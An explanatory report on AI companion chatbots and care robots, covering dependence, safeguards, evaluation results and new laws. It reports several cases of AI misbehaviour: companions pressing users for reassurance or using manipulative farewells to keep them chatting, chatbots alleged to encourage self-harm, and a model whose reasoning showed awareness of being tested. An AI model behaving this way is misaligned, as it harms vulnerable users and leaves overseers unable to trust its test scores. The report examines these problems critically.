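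A compromise would be for the robot to tell carers only what they need to know, such as that the user missed a dose of medicine, and keep conversations private unless someone seems to be in danger. The user should also be able to see what the robot sends.

### Will robots replace human care?

Sparrow and Sparrow also expect robots to leave older people with less human contact. A robot may clean the floor well, but the resident loses a chat with the cleaner. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports that some older people in the studies it covered worried that technology would replace human contact.

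The Tokyo trial is one of the few that measured how often participants saw or spoke to friends and relatives. They did so about 37 times a month, and the robot made no detectable difference. But the uncertainty interval ran from 7.6 fewer contacts a month to 7.8 more, so the trial does not rule out a drop of a fifth.

A trial like this also can't test the most worrying possibility, that an agency gives someone a robot and then cuts their visits, because researchers normally leave other care unchanged to measure the effect of the robot alone. In their paper on detecting depression, Jung and colleagues write that robots can address the cost of staff and visits. But Kim and Jeon conclude that robots should add to human care, preferably with a trained person leading the sessions. If they are right, using robots well won't save much staff time.

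Defenders reply that many people would have no company without a robot. "Who else would entertain me like Hyodol?" asked one of the Korean American users. That is a good reason to let her keep it, but a weaker reason to spend public money on robots, because the money could pay for visits instead. Broadbent puts the price of a PARO at $3,000 to $5,000. At an assumed $25 an hour, $4,000 would pay for 160 hours of visits, or an hour a week for about three years. PARO might still be the better purchase for a care home, where many residents can share one. For one person living alone, visits would probably be better value.

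### Dependence and losing the robot

Very few studies measure whether older people become dependent on a robot, and neither the meta-analysis nor the Tokyo trial did. Plenty of evidence shows that they become attached. Hyodol's owners knit clothes for the doll and tuck it in at night, and one older user told it, "I feel lonely without you." None of this shows harmful dependence, and one woman who said her heart warmed when the doll called her grandma still gave it back.

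In Noufi and Ravi's pilot, the agent stopped calling participants after eight weeks of paid calls, but they could phone it themselves. Eight of the 36 did, making ten calls between them in three weeks. Most people evidently managed without the calls, though some may have found it harder to make a call than to answer one.

In a Norwegian trial that Kim and Jeon reviewed, nursing home residents with dementia took part in group sessions with PARO, the robot seal, for 12 weeks. At a follow-up after the sessions had ended, they were less agitated and less depressed than residents who hadn't taken part, so losing the seal doesn't seem to have harmed them. But they had shared it with a group a few times a week, and losing a talking doll may be harder for someone who wakes up beside it every morning.

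Nobody knows how older people cope after a companion robot is taken away, partly because studies stop measuring too early. In both the Tokyo trial and the eight-month Hyodol study, participants last answered a loneliness questionnaire at the end of their time with the robot, so neither study would have recorded whether they missed it badly two weeks later. Repeating the questionnaire a month or two after the robot is collected would cost very little. The results would also help agencies, because people can lose a robot when funding runs out or a company closes, and they may already have lost a husband or wife.

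## Protective design and how well it works

Follow-up is just as rare for the safeguards that companies add to chatbots. A company can easily test whether a model gives out a helpline number, but the test doesn't show whether anyone calls it. The table sorts the main safeguards by how much we know about their effects on people.

| Safeguard | Trigger | What the user sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
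| Less relationship-seeking manner | None; always on | Fewer claims of feelings, no pleas to stay | Tested on people |
| Encouraging human contact | Loneliness or distress | A suggestion to talk to someone | Human contact tested on people, but not the suggestion |
| Crisis referral | Suicidal talk | A helpline number | Tested on models |
| Parental alerts | Signs of danger on a linked account | The parent gets a message | Tested by adults posing as teenagers |
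| "Not human" reminders | A timer or a new chat | A notice that the companion is an AI | Indirect evidence only |
| Break prompts | A long session | A suggestion to stop for a while | Effect on users unknown |
| Age checks | Signing up, or signs of youth | A request for proof of age, or a teen version | Effect on users unknown |
| No open-ended chat for minors | The user's age | Free conversation disappears | Effect on users unknown |

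### Making companions less needy

Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial gives the best evidence for any of these safeguards, since models that avoided forming relationships reduced attachment without harming people's mental health. People were also slightly less comfortable (2.5 points out of 100) telling these models personal things. Restricting the chatbot's memory made little difference.

Making chatbots colder also has drawbacks. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-avoiding models were less helpful in personal conversations than in political debates, so someone who wants to talk through a break-up may miss the warmth most. That person can also switch to a warmer app with fewer safeguards.

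A narrower change would keep the companion's warmth but remove its demands on the user. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which studies teenagers' overreliance on companions, proposes that a companion should never express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. One woman whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed had a companion that constantly asked her for reassurance that she loved him. She would probably lose little if these requests stopped. The experiments on farewells also support this change, since people left much sooner after a kind goodbye than after a manipulative one.

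### Sending people to other people

OpenAI trains its models to encourage teenagers who may need support to talk to parents, teachers, counsellors or other people they trust. In a trial of 296 students, texting a peer relieved loneliness better than texting a chatbot, which suggests that this is the right aim. The chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

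But the researchers gave those students someone to text. Telling a lonely user to call a friend doesn't give them one, and they may feel dismissed. The chatbot might do better to ask whom they would find easiest to write to, then help with the message. This would still need testing, and it would be bad advice if the chatbot suggested contacting a relative who was abusing the user.

A companion can also weaken these ties by accident. Chen and Hiniker report that when one woman's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how precious the experience was. That may have been true, but if a companion takes the user's side in every family quarrel, the user may find it harder to turn to their family in a crisis.

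*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that safeguards for companion apps miss most emotional support from AI, because people often get it from ordinary assistants without looking for it. Checks on single conversations also miss dependence that builds up over months. The paper proposes separating emotional support from measures of engagement. This seems sensible, since a team that has to increase time spent in the app has a reason to make suggestions to call a friend easy to ignore.

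### How OpenAI tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a test for emotional reliance that the company introduced in October 2025. A language model checks whether ChatGPT's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. Later versions add simulated users that respond to each reply and try to get ChatGPT to break those rules over a long conversation.

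OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on two models that ChatGPT began using in August, gives these results. Each figure is the percentage that followed the rules.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, simulated users | 98.9 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Emotional reliance, teen rules | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Self-harm, simulated users | 96.7 | 90.1 | 91.1 |
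| Self-harm, teen rules | 97.7 | 98.7 | 97.7 |

Sol's only statistically significant decline in the simulated conversations was on self-harm, where the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway and reported no increase in bad replies in online tests. That result is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI estimates that about one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thoughts. An online test therefore needs a lot of traffic to detect a change in how a model handles these messages.

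These percentages count replies, which makes failures look rarer than they would be if OpenAI counted conversations. Suppose a simulated conversation has 20 replies and each has a 96.1% chance of following the rules on emotional reliance. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 replies pass is:

0.961^20 ≈ 0.45

So 55% of the conversations would contain at least one bad reply. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower that figure. OpenAI also chose difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

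According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six teen tests, including emotional reliance. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna did about as well with simulated users as the models they replaced. The same report found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original work, which was done by a mixture of models. If a model can also tell a simulated lonely user from a real one, its score may be too favourable.

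The closest comparison for Anthropic's Claude is INTIMA, a test from outside the company. It counted traits rather than broken rules, so its results can't be compared directly with OpenAI's percentages.

Who does the grading also matters. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, human experts found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, which is still about three-fifths as many as GPT-4o gave. An automated test of two versions of GPT-5 showed compliance rising from 27% to 92%. The two tests compared different models, so neither result confirms the other.

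None of these tests measures whether users become dependent. A reply can follow every rule and still keep someone coming back. The scores would be much stronger evidence that a model protects users if a trial showed that people who use a higher-scoring model for a few months have less trouble cutting down their use.

### Detecting suicidal talk

When ChatGPT recognises that a user may be suicidal, it suggests seeking help and usually gives a crisis line. OpenAI's newer "safety context" feature combines warning signs from different conversations, which might help ChatGPT catch the kind of scattered hints that most models missed in Peart and colleagues' audit. OpenAI reports large improvements on conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, but these results again come from tests of models rather than studies of users.

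According to OpenAI's 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and it may contact the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police at the time, to protect users' privacy.

Arithmetic also counts against automatic referral. Suppose that 500 in every million conversations involve suicidal talk, the same rate that OpenAI reported for messages.

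 The detector catches 95% of these conversations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (its false-alarm rate).

1. It correctly flags 500 × 0.95 = 475 conversations and misses 25.
2. It wrongly flags 999,500 × 0.01 = 9,995 conversations.
3. Of the 10,470 alerts, 475 / 10,470 = 4.5% are correct, or about one in 22.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be about 1,000 false alerts per million messages, and 32% of all alerts would be correct. For rarer problems, a smaller share of alerts would be correct. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages. At that rate, the original detector would produce 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones per million messages.

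Showing a helpline number to 10,000 people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the police to their homes would do serious harm.

Trained staff could check the alerts first. If they passed on 90% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 428 correct and 500 false alerts would remain, so nearly half would be correct. But checking all 10,470 alerts at three minutes each would take more than 500 hours, and strangers would read thousands of private conversations.

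### Parental controls and alerts

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. It promised parents alerts about dangerous chats, control over a study mode, and a chatbot that behaves less like a friend. The Youth AI Safety Institute, run by the non-profit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play. But when the testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, no parent account received an alert. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because if each account had a 50% chance of triggering an alert, 13 accounts would all fail to trigger one only about once in 8,000 tries. The system might treat older accounts differently, since it has more history to use.

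The institute wants teenagers kept off ChatGPT until it is safer. The missing alerts give parents good reason not to rely on the alert system, but they don't show that teenagers would be safer with whatever they used instead.

Alerts that work can also do harm. A teenager may stop confiding or open an account that isn't linked, and a parent may react violently. But an alert from separate software led to Emma's rescue, though partly by luck. To help, an alert needs to reach an adult who will act on it.

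According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI has also released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Future reports could usefully include how many alerts parents received, how many were correct and what happened next.

### Age checks and the end of open-ended chat

OpenAI applies its teen rules to anyone it knows or predicts to be under 18. Those users can't use ChatGPT for romantic role-play, and it suggests breaks during long sessions. The tests of GPT-6 Astra's teen rules were run with these protections on, so the scores apply only to teenagers the system correctly identifies. If age prediction missed one teenager in five, for example, those teenagers would get the adult version.

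Adults whom an age check mistakes for minors may lose a romantic companion overnight or have to prove their age to get it back. Age checks also do nothing to protect adults at risk, such as Austin Gordon and Thongbue Wongbandue.

Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that the company also added self-harm and crisis tools. Kentucky's lawsuit quotes chatbots on the platform encouraging users to starve or injure themselves in 2025, but Oberoi couldn't get similar replies when he tested it. One reporter's test is weak evidence that the chatbots have stopped doing this, and it can't show whether the teenagers who lost access are better off.

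Some teenagers are probably better off after the age restriction, if they spent the time with friends or asleep instead. Others may have lied about their age or moved to a general-purpose assistant. A survey of the same teenagers before and after the restriction could have shown how many did each.

### The dispute over "not human" reminders

Reminders seem harmless, and New York and California require them in some form. Linnea Laestadius, who led the 2022 study of Replika posts, and Celeste Campos-Castillo disagree. In an opinion paper of February 2026, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they make four main claims:

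- People in relationships with chatbots already know that the chatbot isn't human, and become attached anyway.
- People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge or tease them, and confiding brings them closer. A reminder could therefore strengthen the bond.
- An isolated person may feel even more alone on being told that their one source of support isn't human.
- In extreme cases, a reminder that the companion is out of reach in this world might encourage a user to think of dying as a way to join it.

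Several studies support the claim that users already know. But this claim is hard to reconcile with the other three, because a reminder of something people already know shouldn't have much effect, good or bad. For a reminder to hurt, users must be able to put the fact out of their minds while they chat. That is plausible, since people cry at films they know are fiction. Campos-Castillo supports the most serious claim by citing a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join a chatbot. The message shows that such a wish can exist, but it doesn't show that a reminder caused it.

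Some evidence does support reminders. Kleinert and colleagues' experiments suggest that labelling an AI as human or not can matter, at least between strangers. Reminders might counteract the small rise in belief in AI consciousness that Kirk and colleagues found with warm models. Guingrich and Graziano's link between seeing Replika as humanlike and reporting social effects is weaker support, because those effects could be good or bad.

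None of these studies tested repeated reminders on people who had used a companion for months. Until someone does, the safest policy is probably for a chatbot to say it is an AI whenever a user asks or seems confused, never to claim to be human, and not to interrupt someone in distress with a scheduled notice. Laestadius wants research on when to pause reminders, and Michigan State University (2026) says their wording and effect on emotional dependence also need study. A trial could randomly assign existing users to a notice at the start of each chat, regular notices, or notices that pause during distress, and compare loneliness and attachment across the groups.

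### Break prompts

A break prompt appears after a long session and suggests stopping for a while. The user can usually dismiss it with a tap. The prompt's main weakness is that session length is a poor sign of trouble, since Liu and colleagues found that it was barely related to loneliness. A prompt may interrupt someone enjoying a long story and miss someone who opens the app for two minutes whenever they feel anxious.

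The companion can also undo the app's suggestion to take a break by saying it will be lonely, which gives the user two opposite messages from the same company. Limits that users set themselves may work better, as they did for the Reddit user who asked a favourite character to enforce them. To test either approach, a company would have to measure what people do after they leave, because they may close one chatbot and open another.

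### Changing or withdrawing a companion

Safety measures can cause distress of their own, as Replika's users found in 2023 when their companions changed without warning. Past withdrawals and the proposals in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* suggest several ways to make a change easier:

- Tell users what will change, when and why.
- Keep the old version available to existing users for a while.
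- Let them save their conversations, and choose which memories to keep or delete.
- Offer a last conversation, without guilt or pleading.

A companion should probably keep its usual manner in the last conversation. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who said goodbye to the coldest model were several times as likely as others to feel worse about it afterwards. But these people had talked to a cold model all month, so a warm companion that turned cold just before the end might upset its users even more.

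Giving users long notice before changing a companion chatbot can be wrong if the model encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, because every extra week puts more of them at risk. The company could immediately fix how the chatbot replies to users in crisis, and wait to change its personality until users have had time to prepare.

Nobody knows how much notice is best, but companies could find out cheaply with a randomized trial, since they already release many updates to some users before others. They could randomly assign users to receive either two weeks' or two months' notice, then ask everyone a few weeks after the change how they were coping.

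## What laws and regulators require

New York and California were the first US states to regulate companion chatbots. Their first laws mainly cover disclosure and suicide. Two newer laws, which take effect in 2027, restrict how a chatbot may talk to a child. Neither state requires a company to warn users before it changes or shuts down a companion.

| Law | Starts | Protects | Maximum penalty | Who can sue |
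|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | All users | $15,000 a day | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | Anyone a violation injures |
| New York, Article 48 | January 1, 2027 | Under-18s | $25,000 per violation, plus damages and profits | Attorney general |
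| California, SB 1119 | Mostly July 1, 2027 | Under-18s | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents can sue for damages |

### New York's two laws

New York's Article 47 (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, 2025) requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and every three hours if it continues. A violation could cost $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million over a year, regardless of how many people it affected. That could close a small app but would have little effect on OpenAI.

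Governor Kathy Hochul signed Article 48 on October 28, 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe" features that a chatbot may not use with anyone under 18. Some match what families have alleged in court, such as encouraging a child to keep secrets or avoid other people. Others are normal behavior for a companion chatbot, such as claiming human emotions, implying a personal relationship, flattering the user or offering "personal opinions". A deadbot that spoke as a child's dead mother would almost certainly break the rule against posing as a human individual.

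Two of the bans could make chatbots less safe. The first bars a chatbot from using what a child said about their mental health in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before, but OpenAI's "safety context" feature depends on warning signs from earlier conversations. The second forbids unprompted questions about a child's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a teenager mentions suicide and then asks for help with algebra, a chatbot that checks whether they are safe might be breaking the law. The attorney general can write regulations under Article 48 and could usefully clarify how it applies to safety checks.

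Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) that several of the ban's categories are vague or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins.

### California's SB 243 and Adam's Law

*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires a company to say that its companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The company must also have a procedure for handling suicidal talk and publish the details. For users it knows are minors, it must give break reminders every three hours and take reasonable steps against sexual material. From July 2027, companies must report how many crisis referrals they made each year, but not how many people used them.

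California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill hours later, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). The vetoed bill, *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025), would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. Newsom worried that it would cut young people off from AI altogether. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. A year later, Steyer called New York's Article 48 the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country.

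California then passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release or substantially change a companion chatbot, and to reduce those risks (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). By default, children may chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications are off, and so is memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions from age 16. Only a parent can change these settings.

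Companies must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including showing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. This is less strict than New York's ban, because a company that took such measures could defend itself after one bad reply. California also lets a chatbot remember whatever is needed to keep a child safe, which avoids New York's problem with warning signs from earlier conversations.

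Under the new California law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It could therefore comply with a button that calls 988, without alerting a parent. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) overstates this requirement when it reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. A company must also notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

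SB 1119 also seems to leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and the deletion has no start date of its own, so by California's usual rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The replacement duties start on July 1. Until then, the companion laws would not require break reminders for children or measures against sexual material. Companies have little reason to remove features they will need again in July, and other laws still apply, but a child harmed during the gap would have a weaker claim.

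The law also requires independent audits, the first by January 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. These probably include most makers of dedicated companion apps, so the audits will mainly cover large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta.

### Other states and Congress

According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), 12 states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws in Hawaii, New York and California were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

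MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that all the enacted laws require crisis referrals and some form of "not human" reminder. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for all users, while Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require one only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. Connecticut and Rhode Island also require a response when a user talks about harming someone else.

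Washington's law also bars a companion chatbot from building a romantic bond with a minor or asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going, according to IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*. Oregon lets users sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The fixed sum matters because it would be very hard to prove how much a missing reminder harmed someone. A narrower Tennessee law, in force since July 2026, forbids AI systems to present themselves as licensed mental health professionals. It would apply to a "therapist" persona that claimed a licence.

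The federal GUARD Act is still only a bill. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors and make companies check every user's age. In June 2026, the House passed a broader package on children's online safety by 267 to 117, without the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In August, a Senate committee advanced four bills aimed at addictive design and AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

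The federal government may try to overturn state AI laws. Nelson Mullins' *New York laws raise the bar in addressing AI safety* describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. The order also directed officials to draft a federal law overriding state rules, but to leave child safety laws alone, so the companion chatbot laws may not be the first targets.

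### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for AI companions. Since August 2026, it has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Since February 2025, it has also banned systems that manipulate or deceive people, or exploit weaknesses due to age or disability, if this distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

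Significant harm is hard to prove for companion apps. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the most effective manipulative farewell kept people for an extra 82 seconds. A regulator could hardly call that significant harm, although the same tactic every night might harm a depressed teenager who is losing sleep. To prove that, the regulator would need a long-term study of a kind nobody has yet run.

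In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for "human-like" interactive services. The draft would forbid companies to design services with the goal of replacing social contact or creating dependence. Companies would have to give users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and have a human take over the conversation if a user clearly stated an intention to die by suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companions.

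The draft would also require companies to help older users name an emergency contact, and would ban them from offering these users a simulation of a relative or another specific person close to them. This would stop an older widow from talking to a deadbot of her husband, and would probably rule out weekly calls in a copy of a daughter's voice, like those Noufi and Ravi tested. The ban would protect confused people from believing that a relative is really there, but it would also take comfort away from people who know they are talking to a program. The young man who showed photos of the village to his AI grandfather could continue, because the ban covers only older users. These provisions show what the Chinese authorities were considering in 2025, and the final rules may differ.

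### Is it a companion?

The US laws differ in how they define a companion. New York's Article 47 covers a system *designed* to simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. California covers a system that gives human-like replies and is *capable* of meeting a user's social needs. New York's Article 48 covers almost any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, unless it is confined to a task such as customer service.

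| Definition | Replika | ChatGPT used as a friend | ElliQ, a talking care robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Covered | Arguable | Probably covered |
| California, SB 243 and SB 1119 | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| New York, Article 48 | Covered | Covered | Probably covered, but only for minors |

Replika is the easy case, since it remembers its users, messages them first and offers itself as a friend.

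ChatGPT is harder to classify under Article 47. OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT for general tasks, and that ChatGPT mostly answers questions and rarely asks unprompted ones about feelings. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The definition depends on a system's design, so it doesn't matter whether a particular user treats ChatGPT as a friend. Article 47 therefore gives the same protection, possibly none, to someone who says goodnight to ChatGPT every evening and someone who asks it for recipes.

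California's test fits ChatGPT better, because people clearly use it to meet social needs. The test exempts only bots that people use solely as productivity tools. CalMatters (2025) described SB 243 as covering ChatGPT, and it would be odd for legislators to name SB 1119 after Adam Raine if it didn't apply to the chatbot he used. OpenAI supported that law. But companies have tried to shape the definitions in other states, and NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that they want wording that exempts some of their key products.

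ElliQ starts conversations, remembers its owner and asks personal questions, so it seems to meet all three of Article 47's conditions. California exempts voice assistants on stand-alone speakers only if they don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses. ElliQ's makers sell it to do both. PARO, the robotic seal, falls outside all three definitions because it can't talk.

The laws that cover ElliQ do little for its users. Article 48 and SB 1119 protect only children. SB 243 requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would be misled, so a confused user may be misled without getting one. Article 47's three-hour reminder applies to ElliQ's users, but may mean little to someone with dementia. None of these laws limits what a care robot may record, or stops an agency from cutting a person's visits after giving them a robot.

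### Enforcement so far

Italy used a privacy law against Replika years before any law on companion chatbots existed. In February 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante said the app had no working age check, gave children unsuitable replies and posed risks to emotionally vulnerable people. Luka itself chose to remove erotic role-play for users in other countries, which the order did not require. The distress that followed is therefore weak evidence against regulation, and better evidence that companies should plan how they comply.

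In April 2025, the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that its later age checks were still flawed. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its models. The fine came more than two years after the order, which had taken effect immediately.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their chatbots, profit from engagement and limit harm to children. The FTC is using these orders to gather information and hasn't accused the companies of wrongdoing through them. It can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, such as advertising a safeguard that doesn't exist, but it usually can't fine a company for a first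 violation of that ban. Separate rules on collecting data from children under 13 do carry fines.

State attorneys general have brought the largest cases so far, including Kentucky's against Character.AI and the eight states' against OpenAI, relying on older consumer protection laws. A companion law can make such a case simpler. If a chatbot never gives the notice that Article 47 requires, New York's attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone was fooled. Families can't sue under Article 47 themselves, because only the attorney general can enforce New York's two laws.

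### Free speech

Laws that control what a chatbot may say can be challenged under the First Amendment. At an early stage of the Garcia case, the judge declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech, but no higher court has settled the question. Users may have a right to hear what a chatbot says even if the chatbot has no right to say it. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, ruling that a state can't restrict ideas just because it thinks them unsuitable for children.

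New York's ban on "personal opinions" looks especially vulnerable to a court challenge. It could prevent a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old which of two novels it prefers, which is hard to link to any serious harm. Requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI is much easier to defend, because the rule only makes it state a fact. Rules against posing as human or pressing a child to pay fall between the two, since states have long restricted deception in sales. Under both New York laws and SB 1119, if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, so a successful challenge to the opinions rule needn't end the ban on encouraging self-harm.

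### The privacy cost of age checks

To treat children differently, a company has to know which users are children, which usually means checking adults' ages too. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that lawmakers are copying ineffective measures from social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Age checks pose a greater privacy risk for companion chatbots than for most websites, because a leak could connect someone's identity with their most private conversations.

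The new laws try to reduce the loss of privacy from age checks. New York requires companies to offer more than one way to check age, at least one of which must avoid government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the information immediately after the check. In California, a company can rely on an age range sent by the phone's operating system or app store, so it doesn't need to see a document. It can also skip age checks by applying the child protections to everybody, but adults would then face a two-hour limit too, which they would probably dislike.

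These measures address much of the objection, but some people will still stop confiding in a chatbot once it has asked who they are. Parental controls, which Ambrose favours, also reduce teenagers' privacy.

### Isolated teenagers

A ban on companion chatbots could also remove support from teenagers who can't find it elsewhere. A gay teenager with hostile parents, for example, might talk to a chatbot because it is safer than talking at home. This objection is strongest against the GUARD Act, which would end that teenager's access to companion chatbots entirely.

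This argument is weaker against SB 1119, which keeps access open. Two hours a day is far more than the 5 or 10 minutes that participants spent chatting in the main trials. Under the law, the restrictions don't stop a chatbot from giving a child suitable information about abuse, neglect or bullying. A company must tell a child when it notifies a parent of an imminent threat, and should not alert the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. But a teenager without a linked parent account can't turn on the chatbot's memory, so they may have to explain a painful situation again each time.

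Article 48 is less reassuring. It lets children keep using chatbots, but it has no similar clause about abuse, and its bans on emotional questions and remembered confidences apply to the conversations that a teenager with no trusted adult would want. Supporters can reply that a chatbot may still answer the teenager's questions and suggest a counsellor or helpline. New York could help to find out whether that is enough by surveying the same teenagers before January and again some months later, including those who stop using chatbots.
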